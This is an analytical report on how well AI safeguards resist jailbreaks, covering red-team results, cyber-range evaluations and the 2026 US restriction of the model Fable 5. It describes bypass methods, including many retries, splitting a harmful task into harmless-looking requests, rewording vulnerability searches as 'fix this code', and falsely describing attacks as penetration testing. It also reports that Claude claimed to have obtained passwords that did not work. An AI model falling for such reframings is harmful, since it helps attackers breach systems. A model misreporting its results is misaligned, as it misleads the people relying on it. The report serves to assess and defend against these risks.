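An attacker may get past a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts by trying many times. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%.

The 63% figure is based on the simplifying assumption that attempts are independent. Two versions of one prompt often fail for the same reason, so if the underlying idea can't work, rewording it a hundred times won't help. This makes the true probability lower than 63%. But an attacker who can see which attempts came close will improve the next ones, which makes it higher.

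A long attack also has to get past the classifiers many times. If a task takes 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of getting through, all 20 succeed only about 12% of the time. This may be part of why AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on single questions but not reliably on long tasks. The defender's advantage shrinks if the attacker can return to the last successful step after a block and try something else.

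Monitoring lowers an attacker's chance of success because failed attempts leave evidence. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and after each failure there is a 5% chance that the developer closes the account before the next attempt. Even with no other limit on the number of attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding from that account is only about 17%. Ten accounts raise that to about 84%, so the protection monitoring provides depends on how well the developer controls who can open an account.

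A developer could not close 5% of the accounts that trigger a block, either. With the numbers above, 200,000 harmless requests are blocked each day, so if each came from a different person, the developer would shut out about 10,000 innocent users daily. Before closing an account, it needs better evidence than one block, such as a series of related attempts over several days, which it can find only if it has kept the traffic.

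### Why perfect resistance seems out of reach

Anthropic doubts that any model can fully resist jailbreaks and expects that someone will eventually find universal ones. It said this on the day the government restricted its model because of a jailbreak, when the claim served its interests. But it had said much the same when it released Fable 5, and the reasons for the claim don't depend on trusting the company.

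A model's safeguards have to resist attackers while keeping the model useful to everyone else, and for dual-use work these two goals conflict directly. In the Amazon case, according to Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but responded to a request to fix the code. Anyone who fixes a security flaw has to find it first, so a coding assistant that never revealed vulnerabilities would be a bad coding assistant. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it applies to any classifier that judges only the text, however accurate.

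An attacker can also split a harmful task into harmless parts. In one test, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required an exploit for a publicly documented software vulnerability. The testers reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards, one of which Anthropic dismissed as permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, none of which stated the overall goal. The safeguards blocked requests that did state it.

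Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only because a weaker model supplied the decisive parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help. That may be true, but the published results do not include that comparison. The test shows that splitting gets past the classifiers, but it is less clear how much the attacker gains by it.

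No one can test every possible prompt in advance. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 fragments. Almost all are gibberish, but the tiny share that make sense are still far too many to test. Testing therefore cannot prove a model safe, though the number of possible prompts does not prove that a working jailbreak exists.

The best evidence that a universal jailbreak usually exists comes from AISI. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, including a universal jailbreak for each, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. These results don't prove that the next system will have one, and all of the tests came before Fable 5. Still, a developer who claimed to have built an exception would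 need very good evidence.

### How much better classifiers have become

The design of Fable 5's classifiers came from Anthropic's research on weapons-related questions. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked the user's request with one classifier and the model's answer with another. The researchers wrote a "constitution" describing which content is harmful and which is permitted, and used it to generate artificial training examples. When the policy changed, they could generate new examples to match.

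Cunningham and colleagues later found a weakness in this design. Each classifier saw only half of the exchange, so attackers could scatter fragments of a request through harmless material, or have the model phrase its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the question. Both tricks made the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The researchers worried about the large difference between the two attacks because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance even less.

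The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the request and answer together as the model writes. To compare designs, they paid red-teamers to extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
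|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier looks about twice as strong as the older design, but the estimate rests on few jailbreaks. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks. If discoveries come at random, a result of two or fewer would occur about one time in five even with no improvement. The discovery times also suggest an improvement, but they too come from only a few cases. Four jailbreaks of the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

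The final 2026 design adds a probe like the one on Fable 5 and uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the first exchange classifier. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is a good result, although all of the researchers work for Anthropic.

The previous version's record is a reason for caution. In the paid programme, no single jailbreak got that version to answer all eight questions fully either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

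### What testers found in Fable 5

Most of the evidence about Fable 5 comes from Anthropic or from people it paid. The largest single test is a public contest, run on Opus 4.8, in which about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic estimates that the contest involved about 1,000 hours of effort, or roughly 36 seconds per attempt, so many of the attempts must have been quick variations rather than carefully planned attacks. A smaller private contest used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

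In an internal test, Anthropic removed one limit of the public contest by letting the attacker rewind after a block. The automated attacker was built on a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse requests, and it had up to 400 turns to make the target complete a short hacking task. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so the low figure for Fable 5 reflects its safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Some of the tasks were simple and dual use, so Anthropic does not regard the 5% as a serious weakness.

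Professional testers did somewhat better than the crowd. Trajectory Labs found a method that got Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It spent about five more days looking for a universal jailbreak but didn't find one. Another contractor, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to obtain ransomware and failed.

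Two groups tested Fable 5 against jailbreaks that attackers already knew. A partner that Anthropic does not name tried 30 public techniques in single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. The bug-bounty company 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, reports in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that 11 of its techniques worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN's testing ended when Anthropic suspended access, so the true number could be higher. The two tests may have covered different techniques and subjects, and 0DIN has a product to sell. Its count still supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was much harder to break than earlier models.

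The least favourable evidence comes from AISI, the most independent of these testers, which found a single-question jailbreak within hours. AISI warned against using that time to compare Fable 5 with other models, partly because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. But the result suggests that a contest with a hundred thousand amateur attempts may be a poor guide to what a few specialists can do.

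### How long experts need

Experts have so far always found a universal jailbreak, so how long they need is a better measure of a model's safeguards than whether they succeed. AISI reported a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works at AISI, said the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which is about the same ratio.

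Seven hours is a great improvement, but it is still only one working day, and a determined criminal group or a state could easily spend that long. The delay is more of an obstacle to someone acting on impulse, and it gives the developer time to detect the attempt through monitoring.

The time needed to jailbreak a model varies as much between subjects within one model as it does between models. For one model, Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects, presumably because the developer had put its effort into biology. So calling a model "hard to jailbreak" means little without specifying the subject.

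More capable models do not seem to be much harder to jailbreak. Across the models AISI examined, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the progress to effort and investment. If he is right, a company that releases a more capable model without spending more on safeguards should expect it to be about as easy to jailbreak as the last one, and should expect jailbreaks to do more harm.

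### Has anyone found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5?

Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak on 30 June 2026, and it announced none in its system card of 1 September for Fable 5.1. The card's main claim, however, is only that Anthropic had found no evidence of a *critical-severity* jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. In Anthropic's draft grading scheme, a typical critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that took a team of experts several weeks to find might not qualify.

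The evidence for Fable 5.1 is more direct. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in its 74 hours of testing, and 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan wrote its own tasks and ran an automated attacker that had learned from real attack techniques. The attacker asked about 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics and got useful answers to two questions, both dual-use. In 24 further scenarios, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known software vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them, but it did not get a working exploit. Anthropic now permits both identifying known vulnerabilities and writing inputs that demonstrate them.

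## What does an attacker gain from a flaw?

The uplift from a jailbreak is the difference between what an attacker achieves with the jailbroken model and what the same attacker achieves with the best tool already available. Because the attacker's skill affects both results, the same jailbreak can help a novice a great deal and an expert almost not at all.

Test results for several models give an example of the subtraction. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to CAISI (2026), the strongest US models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, reached step 11.

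If steps are a fair measure of progress, jailbreaking one of the strongest US models gained an attacker up to 17.5 steps over using GLM-5.2. When the alternative was Moonshot's Kimi K3, the maximum gain fell by about a third, to 11.5 steps, even though the US model had not changed. The true gains are probably lower, because the testers had switched off the US models' safeguards completely, while a real jailbreak may give only partial access to a model's capabilities. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, did not reliably complete long tasks.

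### How a strong model can give no uplift

A cyberattack through a new software vulnerability requires finding the vulnerability and writing an exploit for it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assesses these two abilities separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

The most informative case on finding vulnerabilities is curl, a widely used code library for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI code scanners on it before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one real vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. An attacker who had jailbroken Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models in the world, to search curl for weaknesses would have gained very little. But curl may have had few bugs left, so the case is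 weaker evidence about programs that nobody has scanned.

Companies in Project Glasswing, by contrast, seemed to find many more vulnerabilities than before. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the project came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found the same bugs with as much spending. Measuring the uplift would require running the new and earlier models on the same code with the same budget.

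The evidence on writing exploits is much clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test this ability, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In CAISI's results on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the strongest models ran code of their choice in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

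In July 2026, a jailbreak that unblocked exploit writing gave an attacker an ability the best open-weight models lacked, while one that unblocked only bug-finding might have given very little. Much of the argument over the Amazon finding is about which of these abilities the prompts unblocked.

### What the strongest models do in a simulated attack

AISI tests models on whole attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several machines and a goal to reach. Its range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must take it over completely. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

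AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the text fragments that models read and write. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect better results.

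AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few runs, chance could easily explain a rise from three to six. The better evidence of improvement is that the new version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial control system and that no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 in AISI's first report on it, which Digital Watch summarises in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

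By December AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted by its builders for the attacker to find. The model starts with no login details and has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's administrator.

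AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Model | Published | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
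| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A true success rate much below 80% would be unlikely to produce twelve successes in twelve runs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026.

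### What the simulations leave out

Nobody defends these networks during an attack. The Last Ones also has no defensive tools, and models face no penalty there for actions that would set off an alarm. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them.

Zero Energy has automated protection, but no security team watches the alerts and responds. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked recent security updates. A router configuration mistake let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. The network is small and has no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

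The missing security team matters because avoiding detection seems to be the skill that has improved least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular judged that Astra could endanger real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular and AISI used different targets, so their results don't contradict each other.

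Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that Zero Energy did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it perhaps likely that the newest models could break into some British organisations without human help, though defenders could detect the attack.

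All these tests measure what a model does alone. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Estimating that from the completion rates would also require knowing what the attacker could do without the models.

### Did Mythos break into classified US systems?

On 11 June 2026, the day before the US order, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke at a hearing in favour of mandatory testing of frontier models before release. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, he said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours", and cited General Joshua Rudd as his source. Rudd heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's Cyber Command.

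The claim is second-hand, since Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him. It spread after The Economist quoted it in an article that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* dates to 14 June. Social media users presented it as a confirmed breach of the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, replied that it would be a mistake to take the quote literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out such caveats.

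Reports agree that Warner was describing an authorised exercise, in which testers reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks. They probably used Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only two days before the hearing. SC Media's *Senate testimony alleges AI model breached NSA systems in hours* links the claim to the jailbreak that led to the US order, but the testers had permission to use Mythos and would not have needed to jailbreak Fable 5.

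TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a weaker version of Warner's claim, saying only that Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours. Finding a vulnerability is a different ability from breaking in through it, and a human team could have carried out any break-in that followed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported in June that no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's claim and that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment. The NSA has not said what the exercise found.

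"Not in weeks, but in hours" is a claim about uplift, because it compares testers who have Mythos with testers who don't. Outsiders can't check it, because there is no public information on which systems the testers attacked, where they started or how long the same team had needed before. Without those details, the claim is weak evidence of what the model did, although it strongly suggests that a senior official was alarmed.

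### What real attackers have done

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic, people chose the roughly thirty targets and built the software that ran Claude's coding tool as an automated attacker. They also approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, when to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Claude scanned the networks, wrote exploit code, tested passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

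Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. They relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, which suggests that Claude gave them speed and scale more than new techniques. Anthropic is the main source for this, since it held the account records.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". AI may have carried out almost all of the individual actions, but people decided whom to attack and why. Booz Allen adds that suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026.

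The best-documented case of 2026 involves ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing that a developer published on the code-sharing site GitHub that summer. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, a person supplies a target and an objective, watches a dashboard and steps in when necessary, while the program splits the objective into tasks for several AI agents. The agents use existing security tools to scan the target, find weaknesses and try to exploit them.

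On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and states were using ARTEX against organisations around the world. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack on users of a ConnectWise backup service gave attackers a way into more than 2,250 customers' systems. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complex attacks, but it did not compare these attacks with what the same people had managed before.

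The scale of the misuse is uncertain. The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, but some of their owners may have been testing their own networks. The FBI's warning came during a run of outages at Microsoft, US banks and the US aviation regulator, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence links the outages to the tool.

When the FBI examined dashboards that attackers controlled, it found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to the models' balance of ability and low price, and to their lack of visible safeguards once a user described the work as penetration testing. So these attackers mostly didn't use the strongest models, and a false description of the job was enough to get help without a jailbreak. They might have done more damage with Mythos 5, but a better safeguard on Fable 5 would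 have done little to stop them.

The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub in October. The FBI has warned that modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition are still in circulation (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*).

### How soon anyone can download the same ability

Restricting a hosted model limits attackers only until they can get the same ability elsewhere. That happens at the latest when an open-weight model has the ability, because anyone can run open-weight models. In July 2026 AISI estimated how far open-weight models are behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model to the earlier closed model that performed about as well.

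AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released 5 months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability. AISI puts the gap between open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

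The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly slowed the testers, who got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again.

These months count from the release of the closed model, not from the day a government acts. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a gap of 4 to 7 months would have brought open-weight models to its level between early August and early November. A restriction that began on 12 June could therefore have been useful for about two to five months. That period would be shorter if a rival released a closed model with similar ability and weaker safeguards, or if someone stole the weights.

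This calculation may be too pessimistic about Mythos, because AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Results for Kimi K3, which came out in mid-July, are mixed. It finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, only three months after the first model to do so. But its average of 17 steps was close to that of Opus 4.6, a model from February, and it failed to run its own code on ExploitBench. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model made progress on the company's hardest set of challenges but produced no verified solutions. A restriction on exploit writing could therefore stay useful for longer than one on bug-finding.

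Defenders have to use that time to find and repair the software vulnerabilities that the stronger model could exploit, because restricting access doesn't fix them. Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the level needed for Zero Energy. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so defenders would have between about six weeks and a little over a year.

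## What happened when the United States restricted Claude Fable 5?

The public could use Fable 5 for a little over three days in June 2026 before Anthropic switched it off to comply with an order from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. These dates are well established because Anthropic published a chronology and reporters obtained the department's letters. Accounts of the phone calls that led to the order come mostly from unnamed sources.

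### What officials knew before the launch

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials about the 9 June release several times beforehand and that they did not object. Anthropic goes further in Axios' *They screwed us*, saying that the government explicitly approved the release. No official quoted in that article confirms this. One of them complained that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen, a risk the company had acknowledged at launch.

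US agencies had been trying out Mythos for several weeks, and several officials worried about what it could do to critical infrastructure such as the financial system, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for inspecting such models early, for up to 30 days according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). The order gave nobody the power to block a release, but *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business) cites multiple sources who said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test.

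Anthropic's relations with the US government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that this expansion helped push the company towards a conflict with the government.

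Officials had probably discussed export controls before they heard about any jailbreak. The White House told Axios that it first threatened to impose them about two weeks earlier, over access to Mythos by a foreign company, apparently SK Telecom. Anthropic's side denies that there was any such threat. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also cites a Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

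### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, so it stood to lose money from a long shutdown. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the first days after launch. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether they did this on their own initiative. An unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

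Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling software vulnerabilities, to review the researchers' report. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she published on the website of her company, Luta Security, gives the fullest public description of the report. The researchers used open-source code with vulnerabilities already listed in a public catalogue, and new code with deliberately planted vulnerabilities. They then went through three steps.

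1. They told three models (Fable 5, Mythos and Opus) to look for security problems in the code. Fable 5 declined.
2. They asked the models to "fix this code" instead. This time Fable 5 complied and produced patches.
3. Working partly by hand, they turned the output into scripts that test the patches.

The researchers could therefore check Fable 5's answers against vulnerabilities they already knew about. This is a sensible way to test whether the safeguards let a task through. It gives much less evidence about how well the model would find unknown vulnerabilities in large programs that people rely on, the ability that made Mythos alarming. But Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could make the same request to find weaknesses in someone else's code.

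Anthropic's description of the finding changed between June 12 and June 30. In its first statement, Anthropic said it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it so far had produced either benign answers or minor findings. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

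This detail matters because Anthropic's own policy lists writing exploits among the tasks that Fable 5 should block. It may be less alarming than it sounds, because the exploit code could be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, although neither she nor Anthropic makes that connection. A script that tests a patch often tries to trigger the vulnerability and checks that nothing happens. Running the same script on the unpatched program can demonstrate the vulnerability.

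### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. It said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the same exploit demonstration. These included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and the older or smaller Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

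If these results are right, the report gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and an order to Anthropic could not affect Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its post does not give the prompts, the number of attempts or how much help each model received. The task is much easier when someone points the model to the right file than when it must search a whole program.

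The argument also has a gap, because two models that both solve easy problems can still differ greatly on hard ones. The comparison shows that Amazon's examples were easy, but it does not show whether "fix this code" would have revealed greater abilities in Fable 5 on harder examples. Finding out would require trying the technique on programs where Mythos 5 succeeds and Opus 4.8 fails. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its post describes no such test.

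Officials and people close to them described a much more serious finding. Axios' sources said the workaround gave access to dangerous parts of Mythos, and Fox Business reported that it gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities, which would make it close to a universal jailbreak. Neither outlet gives an example of a dangerous task that Fable 5 completed, and the prompts Moussouris describes are much less serious than what the two outlets reported.

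The claim that the NSA verified the finding comes from one unnamed senior White House official, who spoke to Politico. We Got This Covered, an entertainment news site, relays it, and Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* similarly reports that officials believed they had "proof". The official's remark does not show whether the NSA only repeated the technique and confirmed that it works, which Anthropic accepts, or also judged the results dangerous, which would contradict Anthropic on the main point.

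Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That agreement would carry some weight because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it concerns the safeguards in general, not how dangerous Amazon's finding was.

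### How independent is Moussouris's reading?

Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. She concluded that the model had simply done useful defensive work, and that nobody could meaningfully prevent this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work in an earlier international export-control agreement.

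However, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she was campaigning against the controls. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says Anthropic is not paying her. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether she described the prompts correctly. Her account of what the researchers typed is specific and fits Anthropic's. Her view that this made the report harmless is a judgement that readers cannot check without the report.

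Moussouris also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it, and about 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very good, but not uniquely so, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that security teams already used other models for the same work. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought other models could do. But according to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is not evidence of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5.

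### How the warning reached the Treasury

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. Herrera and Nolan report that the government then learned of it almost by chance. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

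This version comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, which has an obvious reason to present the call as unplanned. They also said Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. The government restricted only Anthropic's. An administration official told Axios this was because no other model on the market surpassed the level Mythos had set.

Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had all found the workaround while testing the model. That would be much stronger evidence than the calls alone, but neither outlet names the other companies or describes what they found.

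### The calls and the letter of 12 June

Bracy, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in Friday's calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern Time. By about 10pm, users had lost access to the models.

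The White House and Anthropic disagree about most other events of that day. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, a company spokesperson also told Politico that the order came with a deadline.

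| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's side | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the talks began | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to pull the model | The first call brought a 90-minute deadline and no details | Unnamed people on both sides, plus the company spokesperson whom NDTV cites |
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything | For the officials, David Sacks by name but second-hand, and unnamed people. For Anthropic, unnamed people |
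| Whether officials could reach Amodei | Anthropic told them that he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes | Unnamed people on both sides, in Fox Business |
| How serious the finding was | The NSA had verified it | It was narrow, and other models could do the same | One unnamed official; Anthropic on the record |

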